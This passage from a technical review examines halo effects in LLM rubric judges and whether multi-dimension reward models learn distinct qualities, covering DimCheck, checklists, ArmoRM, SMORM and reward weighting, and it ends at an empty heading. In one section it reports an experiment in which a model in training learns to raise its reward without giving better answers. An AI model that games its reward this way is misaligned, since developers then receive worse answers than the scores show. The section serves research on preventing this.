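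| Li and Chaturvedi | Loss of accuracy where dimensions diverge (CorrGap) | Smaller loss for two judges, larger for one |
| Feuer and colleagues | Scores and rankings of whole models | Scores changed greatly, rankings hardly |
| *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* | Accuracy relative to a third model | Little change |

In the most encouraging result, residual halo fell for five of six low-cost judges that scored 125 Portuguese essays on five competencies. Sunkavalli ran this test after the pre-registered study, labels it exploratory, and doesn't report whether the separate scores were any closer to human ones.

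Li and Chaturvedi compared human scores with those of LLM judges that wrote an analysis before scoring. When the judges scored each dimension in a separate call instead of all of them in one, the average CorrGap fell from 0.189 to 0.183 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.205 to 0.164 for Qwen3 32B, but rose from 0.152 to 0.161 for Gemma 3 27B. Only Qwen had a smaller gap on all four tasks.

Both results could be right, because the two measures respond to different things. When a judge writes five scores in one reply, it generates each score partly from the ones before it, so a first score that is too high by chance may raise the rest. Separate calls remove that influence, so residual halo can fall even if the average error stays the same. But the judge still reads the whole essay in every call. If clumsy prose makes it underrate the argument, it can do so in a separate call as easily as in a joint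 one. CorrGap is designed to detect this kind of error, while residual halo misses much of it when the judges react the same way.

The prompts may also have mattered. Sunkavalli's judges returned only scores, which makes it easy to repeat a number. Li and Chaturvedi's joint prompt asked for independent evaluations, and the judges reasoned before scoring. The choice of judge can't be the whole explanation, since both studies used Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B.

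Feuer and colleagues' comparison is less informative about halo. They scored correctness, conciseness and style separately, and found that the models' Elo ratings changed dramatically but their order stayed largely the same. They take this as a sign that joint scoring did not cause the near-identical scores across criteria. However, the models differ so much in ability that their order could easily stay the same even if the judge scored individual answers differently. The joint prompt had also told the judges not to mix criteria, and to ignore completeness when judging correctness, but the scores were evidently still nearly identical.

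The newest comparison, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, September 2026), tests three low-cost judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek against Jev, a classifier-like model that gives probabilities for the permitted answers and writes no text. The judges scored nine sets of human-rated texts, first one criterion at a time and then with the whole rubric at once. With one criterion at a time, they were significantly more accurate than Jev in 4 of 27 comparisons and less accurate in 4. With the whole rubric, they were more accurate in 3 and less accurate in 4.

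These comparisons are indirect, and the two runs took place eight days apart, so an unannounced model update could have affected the results. Still, they suggest that separate calls did not improve accuracy much. Separate calls cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, a smaller increase than the increase in the number of requests. A developer who needs profiles could reasonably pay that for a trial, especially with a judge that returns only numbers.

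### Instructions and edited reasoning

A cheaper idea is to tell the judge not to let other dimensions affect the score. Li and Chaturvedi tried this along with several more elaborate methods. The table gives the average CorrGap over their four tasks:

| Method | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension per call | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.164 |
| The same, told to ignore other dimensions | 0.186 | 0.163 | 0.161 |
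| Most common score from five runs | 0.188 | 0.168 | 0.170 |
| A critic checks the analysis and revises the score | 0.187 | 0.163 | 0.158 |
| DimCheck | 0.164 | 0.142 | 0.139 |

The instruction made almost no difference on average. It reduced the gap on stories for Gemma and Qwen, but Qwen's agreement with people on review summaries fell from 0.376 to 0.260. If a judge can't detect the influence, as the students who rated the Belgian lecturer couldn't, it may be unable to follow an instruction to remove it.

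Running the judge five times did not help either. Repetition reduces random variation, but if a defect in the text causes the error, the judge will probably make the same error every time. The critic lowered Qwen's gap slightly, but all three judges' agreement with people fell.

DimCheck, Li and Chaturvedi's own method, edits the judge's reasoning. It works like this for one dimension, such as relevance:

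1. The judge writes an analysis of the text's relevance and gives a score.
2. A model reads the analysis with the definitions of relevance and one other dimension, such as coherence. It deletes any evidence that concerns coherence but not relevance, and adds nothing.
3. The model repeats this for each remaining dimension, working on the already edited analysis. If an edit would delete everything, DimCheck discards that edit.
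4. If the analysis has changed, the judge reads the text and the edited analysis and gives a new score. Otherwise the original score stands.

In one example, Qwen3 32B rated how well a story fitted a prompt about a woman in blue. It gave the story a 2, partly because the plot lacked a clear structure and jumped between events. After DimCheck removed those complaints, the judge gave it a 3, the same as the human score.

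DimCheck reduced the average gap for all three judges, but only by 10% to 15%, and all three still had significant gaps on every dimension of the news summaries. Part of the remaining gap may come from errors in the human scores, which editing the judge's reasoning cannot remove. Overall agreement with people barely changed, from 0.415 to 0.420 for Llama, 0.404 to 0.403 for Gemma and 0.407 to 0.404 for Qwen.

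The edits seem sound. Li and Chaturvedi showed annotators 60 pairs of analyses. In each pair, DimCheck had flagged only one analysis as containing irrelevant evidence. Most annotators agreed with DimCheck on 95% of the pairs for Llama and 85% for Gemma and Qwen.

DimCheck's edits changed between 56% and 84% of the analyses, depending on the judge, but only 8% to 10% of the scores. Many of the irrelevant remarks may not have affected the scores in the first place. The judge may also form the same impression again when it rereads the text being scored, so that removing the written reason doesn't remove its influence. An experiment that edits that text could distinguish between these explanations.

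The method is also slow. With Llama 3.3 70B on four graphics cards, scoring the news summaries took about 20 minutes and editing the analyses took about 120 more. A smaller model trained to make the edits took about 20 minutes on one card, and its results were close to those of the full method. A developer who scores millions of answers during training would probably need the smaller model. DimCheck does not help with judges that give a score without written reasons.

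### Yes-or-no questions

Checklists replace a broad scale with narrow questions, in the hope that a specific question leaves less room for an overall opinion. Li and Chaturvedi tested CheckEval, which asks several yes-or-no questions per dimension, on news summaries and conversations. In each cell below, the number before the arrow comes from ordinary ratings and the number after it from the checklist:

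| Judge | Gap, news summaries | Agreement with people, news summaries | Gap, conversations | Agreement with people, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.300 → 0.253 | 0.461 → 0.433 | 0.131 → 0.183 | 0.533 → 0.464 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.263 → 0.225 | 0.441 → 0.388 | 0.107 → 0.122 | 0.511 → 0.422 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.253 → 0.247 | 0.418 → 0.434 | 0.101 → 0.140 | 0.491 → 0.421 |

The checklist reduced the gap on news summaries but increased it on conversations. It also lowered agreement with people in five of the six cases. On the answers where one dimension differs most from the rest, the checklist agreed with people less than ordinary ratings did in all six cases, even though a halo-free method should do best on those answers.

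These results count against one set of checklists, not narrow questions in general. FactScore also uses narrow questions and had no significant gap, but its questions have answers the judge can look up. Whether a reply is engaging is still a matter of opinion, and reducing that opinion to a yes or no may just lose detail. Checklists therefore look most promising for dimensions made up of verifiable parts, such as factual accuracy or compliance with instructions.

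For human raters, Kim suggests a related format in which people answer a chain of yes-or-no questions and don't learn the final score until the last one. That would make it harder to aim for a score that matches their overall opinion, though Kim's experiment did not test it.

### Scoring an essay against its own average

Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) propose judging essays by their profiles, meaning each essay's strengths and weaknesses relative to its own average. Suppose one judge gives an essay 3 for content, 3 for organisation, 4 for vocabulary and 2 for grammar. A second judge likes the essay more and gives it 4, 4, 5 and 3. Subtracting each judge's average for the essay removes this difference in overall opinion and leaves both judges with the same profile of 0, 0, +1 and −1.

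Subtracting a judge's average score from each dimension's score works when a general impression raises or lowers every score by the same amount. It doesn't remove confusion between particular dimensions. If a judge takes a point off grammar because of bad spelling, that error remains after the subtraction. Subtraction also discards the essay's overall quality, so a developer who wants to rank answers needs to keep the average as a separate score.

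Profiles need a different check from ordinary scores, because the subtraction changes the correlations. The four numbers in a profile must add up to zero, so when one rises, the others must fall on average. If the four numbers vary equally, the correlations between them average −0.33, even if the original scores were pure noise. The check should be whether two independent raters produce similar profiles for the same answer, and whether the strengths and weaknesses in those profiles match outside evidence such as a fact-check.

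### Why a lower correlation is not the goal

Sheppard (2019), in *Checking Your Analytic Performance Rubrics for a Halo Effect*, recommends that teachers correlate the columns of their own rubrics. Sheppard did this with 122 of her scores for student-led discussions, found correlations between −0.02 and 0.34, and concluded that halo had not strongly influenced the scores. That may be right, but careless or inconsistent marking would also have produced low correlations, and nobody else had scored the discussions to check for this.

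The variance model shows how badly this check can mislead. Suppose two developers start with the strong-halo judge, whose impression accounts for half the variance in its scores. One removes the impression completely. The other adds random noise with as much variance as the original scores, as a confusing prompt might do by accident.

| Judge | Correlation between dimensions | Correlation of a score with the true quality | Reliability of the difference between two scores |
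|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Impression removed | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Noise added | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.08 |

The noisy judge has the lowest correlation between dimensions but is the worst by the other two measures. A developer who looked only at the first column would choose it. In the middle row, removing a uniform impression makes each score more accurate but does not improve the profile.

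To show that a change helped, a developer needs a standard for each dimension that is independent of the judge's impression. For correctness, that could be a fact-check. For clarity, it could be ratings from people who score nothing else, or a test of whether readers understood the answer. The sample should include many answers that are good in one way and bad in another. Answers edited to change a single quality are also useful.

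Li and Chaturvedi report agreement with people on the half of the texts where the target dimension differs most from the others. DimCheck raised this agreement from 0.328 to 0.342 for Llama, from 0.320 to 0.329 for Gemma and from 0.325 to 0.339 for Qwen. Using separate calls instead of joint ones raised it from 0.325 to 0.328 for Llama and from 0.309 to 0.325 for Qwen, but lowered it from 0.321 to 0.320 for Gemma. So both methods can make scores more accurate where telling the dimensions apart matters most, but only slightly, and the benefit of separate calls depends on the judge.

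## Do reward models trained on several dimensions learn several things?

Even if raters distinguish the dimensions, a reward model may merge them. In the one direct comparison, training on extra dimensions made little difference to how often a reward model picked the better of two answers. Few experiments have tested the separate question of whether each output measures the quality it is named after.

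### One language model, several outputs

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, describe the design that NVIDIA uses for its HelpSteer data. A language model processes the request and the answer, and its last layer represents them as a long list of numbers, called *features*. A Llama model with eight billion parameters has 4,096 of them. One more layer turns the features into scores. If f stands for the features and w_k for the weights of dimension k, then

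score_k = w_k · f,

which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. Training adjusts the weights and the language model to make the squared differences between the predicted scores and the raters' scores as small as possible, summed over all the dimensions.

Five outputs need only about 20,000 weights in the eight-billion-parameter model. But each output's weights are a direction in the space of features, so two outputs whose weights point the same way will rank all answers identically, whatever the developer calls them.

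### Why similar ratings give similar outputs

Suppose that the ratings on two dimensions, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, correlate at ρ. Then

rating_2 = ρ × rating_1 + u,

where u is the part of the second rating that the first doesn't predict. For a fixed set of features, the best-fitting weights obey the same equation:

w_2 = ρ × w_1 + w_u,

where w_u is the set of weights that best predicts u. If nothing in the features predicts u, then w_u is zero and the second output is a scaled-down copy of the first. The outputs can point in different directions only if the features predict what is different about the ratings. With HelpSteer2's correlation of 0.943 between helpfulness and correctness, u has only 11% of the variance of a correctness rating, and much of that is probably noise.

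Training the language model as well makes collapse more likely, because all the outputs share its features. Predicting four scores with squared error is mathematically equivalent to predicting their four principal components. In the earlier no-halo example, where every pair of dimensions correlates at 0.7, the first component has 77.5% of the variance. Leaving out random error, which no model can predict, raises its share to 91%. Training therefore mostly favours features that predict general quality. A model that also predicted the other 9% would have a smaller error, so collapse isn't inevitable, but learning to predict it may take many more ratings.

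A reward model can also learn more halo from one AI judge's ratings than from a crowd's. It receives only the text, so it can't predict one person's private liking for an answer. If many people share the rating work, their private impressions act as noise, and training partly averages out the halo. In the strong-halo example, the outputs of an ideal reward model would then correlate at 0.67. An AI judge's impressions depend on the text, so a reward model can learn them. If they were fully predictable from the text, the outputs in the same example would correlate at 0.88.

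### Helpfulness alone against all five

Wang and colleagues tested whether training on the four HelpSteer2 dimensions other than helpfulness improves a reward model. They trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as a reward model twice, once on all five dimensions and once on helpfulness alone. They then ran both models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons, to measure how often each gave the better of two answers the higher score.

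| RewardBench category | Five dimensions | Helpfulness only |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.0 | 97.2 |
| Chat-Hard | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 94.6 |
| Reasoning | 95.1 | 95.8 |
| Average | 92.4 | 93.0 |

A difference of 0.6 points is too small to show that the extra dimensions do harm. It would amount to about 18 comparisons if all of them counted equally, and the two models also used different learning rates. The five-output model scored slightly higher on Chat-Hard, where both answers are good and one is better. But training on four more ratings per answer didn't visibly improve overall performance. The researchers add that a single output is simpler because it avoids conflicting objectives and the need to choose weights.

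The raters had also said which of the two answers they preferred and by how much, and this second measure of overall quality seems to have been more useful than the four narrower ratings. Further training the helpfulness-only model on these preferences raised its score from 93.0 to 93.7 with one of three training formulas, while the other two gave 93.0 and 92.7. The preferences contain finer distinctions than a five-level scale can record. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

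RewardBench can't show whether the other four outputs carry separate information, because the five scores have to be combined into one number before the test. Even a perfect verbosity output would hardly improve the benchmark score, since verbosity in HelpSteer2 is almost unrelated to helpfulness. And if the developer puts all the weight on helpfulness, two reward models with the same helpfulness output will get the same score, even if the other four outputs are accurate in one model and copies of helpfulness in the other.

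A higher score for the five-output model wouldn't have shown that it learned several things either, because averaging noisy predictions of one quality also raises accuracy. A better test would compare each output with new human ratings on every dimension. If the model learned distinct qualities, its correctness output should predict correctness ratings better than its helpfulness output does, particularly for answers that are much more helpful than correct or the reverse.

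### Apertus 1.5 drops three dimensions of four

*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar choice in the training of Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from Swiss institutions. In one stage of training, an AI judge replaces the reward model and scores the model's answers, producing the kind of ratings that a reward model learns from. The team already had a rubric with four dimensions and wanted to know whether one dimension would be enough.

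The test used 60,829 prompts from ActiveUltraFeedback, with answers from a pool of 30 models. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B had scored the answers on all four dimensions. The raw scores correlated at 0.749 to 0.849, but hard prompts and weak models lower all four scores together. To remove both effects, the team subtracted the prompt's average and the model's average from each score and added back the overall average. For example, if an answer scores 4 on honesty, and the average honesty score is 3.5 for its prompt, 3.8 for its model and 3.4 overall, the adjusted score is 4 − 3.5 − 3.8 + 3.4, or 0.1.

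The adjusted scores had these ordinary (Pearson) correlations:

| | Honesty | Instruction-following | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.710 | 0.748 | 0.644 |
| Honesty | – | 0.680 | 0.745 |
| Instruction-following | – | – | 0.641 |

Rank correlations differed from these by at most 0.042. Xu and colleagues concluded that scoring one dimension instead of averaging four was "a safe simplification", and they scored only helpfulness.

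The adjusted figures are the right ones to use here because the training stage compares answers that one model gave to one prompt. They imply that the first principal component accounts for about 77% of the variance, compared with 81% to 89% for the raw correlations. The second component accounts for about 10% and mostly contrasts helpfulness and instruction-following with honesty and truthfulness. This grouping is sensible, and it would not appear if the judge had simply given each answer the same score on all four dimensions. But because a single judge gave all the scores, the 77% includes any halo effect.

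The helpfulness score alone is a fairly good substitute for the average of the four scores, correlating with it at 0.88 if all four vary equally. But it explains only 41% to 56% of the variance in each of the other three, so a developer who needs to know whether an answer is truthful would lose a lot of information by relying on it.

The team also tested each score on three benchmarks where the better answer is known. Averaged over the three, the four dimensions were almost equally accurate, at 77.3% to 77.8%. That average obscures the results on one of the benchmarks, RM-Bench, whose hard comparisons test whether a judge can put substance ahead of style.

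| RM-Bench comparisons | Helpfulness | Instruction-following | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.5 | 87.8 | 85.5 | 82.2 |
| Normal | 81.7 | 81.7 | 82.2 | 82.3 |
| Hard | 67.9 | 71.5 | 74.6 | 80.4 |

On the hard comparisons, truthfulness scored 12.5 points higher than helpfulness. The two scores are usually similar, but they differ when an answer is more attractive than it is sound, and training can push a model towards such answers. Truthfulness also scored slightly higher on the three-benchmark average, but the team did not choose it because its low correlations made it the least representative of the rubric. Developers who choose the most representative dimension will tend to discard the one with the most information that the others lack.

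Replacing the average of all four scores with helpfulness alone may have done less harm than these figures suggest, because the team also switched to a newer judge, Qwen3.6-27B. Its helpfulness score reached 80.9% on the hard comparisons, so the better judge made up for the loss. But the benchmark results don't include the four-score average, so they can't show how much the replacement hurt performance.

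### ArmoRM: nineteen outputs and a changing mixture

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) present ArmoRM, the best-known argument for more outputs. They took a reward model that gave a single score, kept its eight-billion-parameter language model frozen, and fitted 19 new outputs to ratings from eight datasets. A small second network sets the weight of each output using only the prompt. For instance, it can give more weight to safety when the prompt requests dangerous information, and to helpfulness when the prompt is a maths problem.

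The 19 outputs cover fewer than 19 distinct qualities. Several are overall scores from different datasets, and the developers kept near-duplicates, such as HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness, because different raters had used different rubrics.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on an older version of the RewardBench total, while a single-score model on the same frozen language model scored 83.6. ArmoRM's lead was largest on Chat-Hard (76.8 against 65.1) and reasoning (97.3 against 86.4), and it was slightly behind on ordinary chat. These totals aren't comparable with the 92.4 and 93.0 above because the older version also counts a fifth category at half weight.

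The number of outputs can't explain this gain by itself. On a frozen language model, a fixed mixture of 19 outputs is

a_1 (w_1 · f) + … + a_19 (w_19 · f) = (a_1 w_1 + … + a_19 w_19) · f,

which is a single output with a single set of weights. Anything that a fixed mixture can do, one output can do too. The gain must come from better weights, which the new training data could have supplied, or from letting the mixture change with the prompt. ArmoRM also has a correction for length, but that only changes the weights.

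A changing mixture helps only if the outputs differ. If all 19 pointed in the same direction, changing the mixture would stretch or shrink the scores for a prompt without changing which answer came first. So if the second network contributes much of the gain, at least some of the outputs must carry separate information. The published comparison doesn't isolate that network's contribution. To do so, it would also need a model with a single output fitted to the same data and a model with all 19 outputs in a fixed mixture.

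### Correlation as a reason to train together

*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that correlation between dimensions is what makes training on them worthwhile, though so far it has looked like a reason to drop some of them. The paper's reward model, SMORM, uses one language model to produce both a single score, trained on preferences between answers, and a set of dimension scores, trained on ratings. The preferences and ratings can come from different datasets.

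Their main theorem relates the single score r_s to the average of the dimension scores r_m:

r_m ≥ c × r_s − ε.

If c is 0.5 and ε is 0.2, an answer with a single score of 4 must have an average dimension score of at least 1.8. Roughly, c is the average lead that the dimension scores give preferred answers over rejected ones, divided by the lead that the single score gives them. The positive correlation in the argument is the theorem's assumption that the dimension scores do not, on the whole, favour the rejected answers. This assumption is reasonable, since people usually prefer answers that also get higher ratings.

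The guarantee is weak because the theorem also assumes that the features have a maximum size, which means some ε satisfies the inequality for any two outputs, related or not. The bound is informative only when ε is small, which requires the single score and the average dimension score to point in nearly the same direction. It also covers only the average, so dimension scores of 4, 4, 4 and 0 satisfy it as well as four 3s, even if the 0 is for correctness. A model with four identical outputs could satisfy it perfectly. The theorem helps explain how related tasks can support each other, but it gives no reason to expect the dimensions to stay distinct.

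A second theorem states that joint training makes both kinds of score more accurate when there is enough data, because both datasets help to train the same language model. The experiments agree. These are the RewardBench results for the average of the dimension scores:

| Language model | Source of the ratings | Trained on ratings only | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 50.6 | 63.6 |
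| Gemma 2B | HelpSteer2 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B | HelpSteer2 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

Joint training also improved the single score. For Gemma 2B, its accuracy rose from 68.2 to 72.8 with UltraFeedback and from 64.2 to 71.0 with HelpSteer2.

But each joint model was trained on two datasets and each baseline on only one. In the last row of the table, the joint model had 40,000 preference comparisons as well as HelpSteer2's 20,000 rated answers. More data of almost any relevant kind might have helped. To test whether the *dimensions* matter, one could train the same joint model on a single overall rating per answer and see whether the gain disappears. The paper's headline claim that a 7B model outperforms a 70B one also rests on a narrow margin, 89.0 against 88.8.

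Zhang and colleagues' experiments on reward hacking, in which a model in training finds ways to raise its reward without giving better answers, are more persuasive. The researchers trained Gemma 2B to increase its score from various reward models and checked its answers with a larger reward model that was not used in the training. With an ordinary single-score reward model trained on the same kind of prompts, the reward kept rising while the larger model's score rose slowly and then fell. With SMORM, both the reward and the larger model's score kept rising.

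In a harder version, with prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data, they also combined separately trained single-score and multi-dimension models. SMORM did better than this pair, which had both kinds of data, so the shared language model seems to matter as well as the extra data. SMORM's single score also worked about as well alone as when averaged with the dimension scores. Training on ratings of several dimensions may therefore improve the model's features even if the developer never uses the separate outputs. The larger model gives only an overall score, so its results can't show whether those outputs remained distinct.

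### Looking inside ArmoRM

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared ArmoRM's internals with those of Skywork-Reward, a single-score model of the same size. Nadaf used about 695 RewardBench pairs, grouped under helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity, and found each group's average direction from the rejected answer's features to the preferred answer's. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosines ranged from 0.534 to 0.917 in Skywork-Reward and from 0.341 to 0.954 in ArmoRM.

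Nadaf also listed the ten parts of each model that contributed most to the reward in each group. Any two of Skywork-Reward's lists shared nine or ten parts, while any two of ArmoRM's shared six to eight. Nadaf concludes that Skywork-Reward, the single-score model, uses the same parts for every quality, and that ArmoRM, the multi-dimension model, uses more specialised ones.

This is weak evidence that ArmoRM learned several things, because its language model came from a single-score reward model and the developers froze it before fitting the 19 outputs. The directions in its features therefore can't result from training on 19 dimensions. They more likely reflect differences in the two language models' earlier training.

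The lists of parts do depend on ArmoRM's outputs, but Nadaf averaged the 19 sets of weights, which ignores how their mixture changes. Parts with large contributions also weren't necessarily important. When Nadaf replaced each part's activity on a preferred answer with its activity on the rejected one, the effects on the reward had an average rank correlation with the contributions of −0.256 in Skywork-Reward and −0.027 in ArmoRM. That check used only one pair of answers per quality.

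Comparing ArmoRM's 19 sets of weights with one another would be more direct, and Nadaf's software can extract them, but the angles between them could be misleading. If two features nearly always rise and fall together, two outputs that each use only a different one of them have weights at right angles but give almost the same scores. Correlating the 19 scores over a large set of new answers would be safer.

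### Directions that nobody labelled

A reward model's features may contain information that its output doesn't use. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, looked for separate preferences in ordinary comparisons, without ratings on individual dimensions. For each of about 550,000 pairs, they subtracted the rejected answer's features from the preferred answer's. They then ran a principal component analysis on the differences and used each component as the weights of a new output.

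The first component picked the better answer about as often as a trained single output did. With a small Gemma reward model, the first component scored 73.5% on RewardBench and the single output scored 73.3%. With a Llama reward model, the scores were 86.9% and 86.2%. This fits a dominant general factor, but both language models had already been trained as single-score reward models, which would make that direction prominent.

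Later components did much better on particular qualities. With the Gemma model, the tenth component chose the more entertaining answer 96.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for the trained output. Luo and colleagues picked such examples from 100 components after seeing the results, which inflates the scores, but a component that guessed at random would be very unlikely to reach 96% on more than 80 comparisons. The method forces the components to be at right angles to one another, so their being so is not evidence about human preferences.

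The researchers also tested whether a mixture of outputs could adapt to a new preference. They gave each method five sample comparisons for a quality such as humour, scientific rigour or ease of use, and used these to set the weights. The single trained output had no weights to set. The table gives average accuracy over five qualities:

| Outputs | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One trained output | 71.4 | 84.4 |
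| Several outputs trained on the same preferences | 72.1 | 83.2 |
| Random directions, uniform | 84.8 | 82.3 |
| Random directions, Gaussian | 77.1 | 87.5 |
| Principal components | 90.0 | 93.1 |

The trained outputs were hardly better than a single output with Gemma and slightly worse with Llama, even though the design included a component meant to keep them different. All of them had learned from the same overall preferences, so combining them in a new way could change little. Even random directions did better in three of the four cases, simply because they differed from one another. The features evidently contained information about humour and ease of use that the trained outputs did not capture, and five comparisons focused on one quality were enough to use it.

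## How should scores on overlapping dimensions be combined into a reward?

Reinforcement learning requires one number per answer, so developers usually combine a rubric's scores in a weighted sum. If the dimensions overlap, the weights hardly change how the sum ranks ordinary answers, but they can still determine which answers a model learns to write.

### What HelpSteer2's weights do

The reward Wang and colleagues built from HelpSteer2 was 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. Coherence has about a quarter of the total weight but much less than a quarter of the influence, because its scores have a standard deviation of 0.65, against 1.27 for the other two dimensions. Raising helpfulness by one standard deviation adds 0.83 to the reward, compared with 1.02 for correctness and 0.29 for coherence.

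The published standard deviations and correlations also show how closely this reward follows helpfulness alone. One correlation is missing, between correctness and coherence. If it is 0.5, the reward has a standard deviation of 1.979, and its correlation with helpfulness in the human ratings is

(0.826 + 1.015 × 0.943 + 0.292 × 0.498) / 1.979 = 0.97.

Each term in the numerator is the amount that a one-standard-deviation increase in a dimension adds to the reward, multiplied by that dimension's correlation with helpfulness. The assumed value of 0.5 has little effect on the result, which would be at least 0.95 for any value compatible with the published correlations.

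| Dimension | Share of the weights | Share of the reward's variance | Correlation with the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 34% | 41% | 0.97 |
| Correctness | 42% | 50% | 0.98 |
| Coherence | 24% | 9% | 0.61 |

Wang and colleagues tuned the weights on a benchmark, but an unweighted sum of the three scores would correlate with their reward at 0.998 on the human ratings.

### An old result about weights

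Psychologists noticed in the 1970s that weights often matter very little. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes work he and Bernard Corrigan published in 1974. They predicted outcomes such as students' grades from several measurements, using 10,000 sets of random weights. They fixed only the signs, so that a better measurement always raised the prediction. For first-year grades at the University of Illinois, predictions from random weights correlated with the real grades at 0.51 on average, compared with 0.60 for equal weights and 0.57 for weights fitted to one set of students and tested on others.

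Wainer's *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976) calculates how much is lost by giving all predictors equal weights. If the best weights for k uncorrelated predictors are uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75, Wainer puts the expected loss from using 0.5 for all of them at less than k/96 of the variance. The proof omits a division by the width of the interval, so the correct figure is k/48, which is still only about 4% for two predictors. Wainer's advice to use equal weights requires that every predictor point in the right direction and that the predictors correlate positively. Dawes adds that they also need a common scale, or the one that varies most will dominate.

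The role of correlation is easy to see with two qualities, X and Y, that vary equally. One developer rewards X + 2Y and another rewards 2X + Y. If X and Y correlate at ρ, the two rewards correlate at

(4 + 5ρ) / (5 + 4ρ).

This is 0.99 when ρ is 0.943, as in HelpSteer2, and still 0.80 when the qualities are uncorrelated. But it falls to 0.50 when ρ is −0.5, and to zero when ρ is −0.8.

### Why training can make the weights matter

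McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, says that qualities are often negatively correlated among the options a decision-maker is seriously considering. Nobody needs weights to reject an option that is worse in every way. Among the remaining options, any that is better on one quality must be worse on another. McClelland accepts the mathematics of equal weights but says that it concerns prediction across all the options, whereas a decision aims to pick the best one.

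Training a language model is closer to picking than to predicting, because it makes the highest-scoring answers more common. Suppose that two qualities are normally distributed and correlate at 0.7, and that somebody keeps only the answers with the highest totals. Selection alone changes the correlations:

| Answers | Correlation between X and Y | Correlation between the rewards X + 2Y and 2X + Y |
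|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Best 10% | −0.02 | 0.79 |
| Best 1% | −0.29 | 0.66 |

Among the best answers the totals are all similar, so most of the remaining variation is in how each answer reached its total.

Rare answers can make the choice of weights matter even when two rewards are almost perfectly correlated. Imagine that a model's answers to a question are scored on correctness and apparent helpfulness. Of every 100 answers, 33 score 1 on both, 33 score 2 on both, 33 score 3 on both, and one is a confident error that scores 0 for correctness and 4 for apparent helpfulness. Reward A gives correctness a weight of 0.2 and apparent helpfulness 0.8, while reward B uses 0.3 and 0.7. The two rewards correlate at 0.999 over the 100 answers, but the error gets the highest score of all under A, 3.2, and only 2.8 under B, less than the answers that score 3 on both.

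A good answer gets 3 from both rewards. The confident error gets 3.2 from A and 2.8 from B. If a developer draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, this is how often the error wins:

| Answers drawn | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 16 | 15% | under 0.1% |
| 64 | 47% | almost never |
| 256 | 92% | almost never |

Reinforcement learning applies the same kind of pressure through a different procedure. A developer who compared A and B on a random sample would have called them interchangeable.

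In HelpSteer2's reward, one point of correctness counts as much as 1.23 points of helpfulness. An answer that loses three points of correctness would have to gain 3.7 points of helpfulness to make up for it, which is nearly impossible if the helpfulness score is accurate. Helpfulness can offset a smaller loss of correctness, or a serious error if the answer is fluent and a halo effect raises its correctness score as well. Better weights can't correct the halo effect, because the error is already in the scores.

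According to McClelland, the order of the weights matters more than their exact size. In one example, the options lie on a quarter-circle, so gaining on one quality means losing some of the other, and the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Choosing with equal weights gets about 90% of the best possible value, while swapping the two weights gets only 60%. Any weight between 0.6 and 0.9 on the more important quality gets at least 95%.

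### What happens when the correlation reverses

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) tested part of this argument with UltraFeedback's scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following, and used it to label the better answer in each pair. They then trained reward models on only the texts and labels, using sets of pairs in which the two scores were correlated to different degrees. They tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training set, and on pairs where the two scores were negatively correlated.

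| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The two scores have a correlation of 0.63 across all of UltraFeedback. When the correlation in the training data is 0.6, accuracy is 8.1 points lower on pairs where the correlation is reversed. The training data doesn't account for the whole drop, because even the model trained on uncorrelated scores loses 4.8 points on the reversed pairs, which are probably harder. It is fairer to compare models down the last column. Moving from uncorrelated to highly correlated training data lowers accuracy by 6.7 points on the reversed pairs but only 1.7 on the familiar ones, so an ordinary test set would miss most of the loss.

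A formula turned the two scores into preference labels, so no halo effect could enter at that step. Correlated qualities alone were enough to weaken the reward model. The experiment tested only the reward model, so it doesn't show what a language model would learn from it.

In HelpSteer2, reinforcement learning on the combined reward lowered the model's score from 60.3% to 56.3% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models choose true statements over common misconceptions. The score fell even though correctness had the largest weight in the reward. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions. The reward formula can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained on pairs of answers ranked by the same reward scored 63.3%.

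### One score, merged scores or new weights

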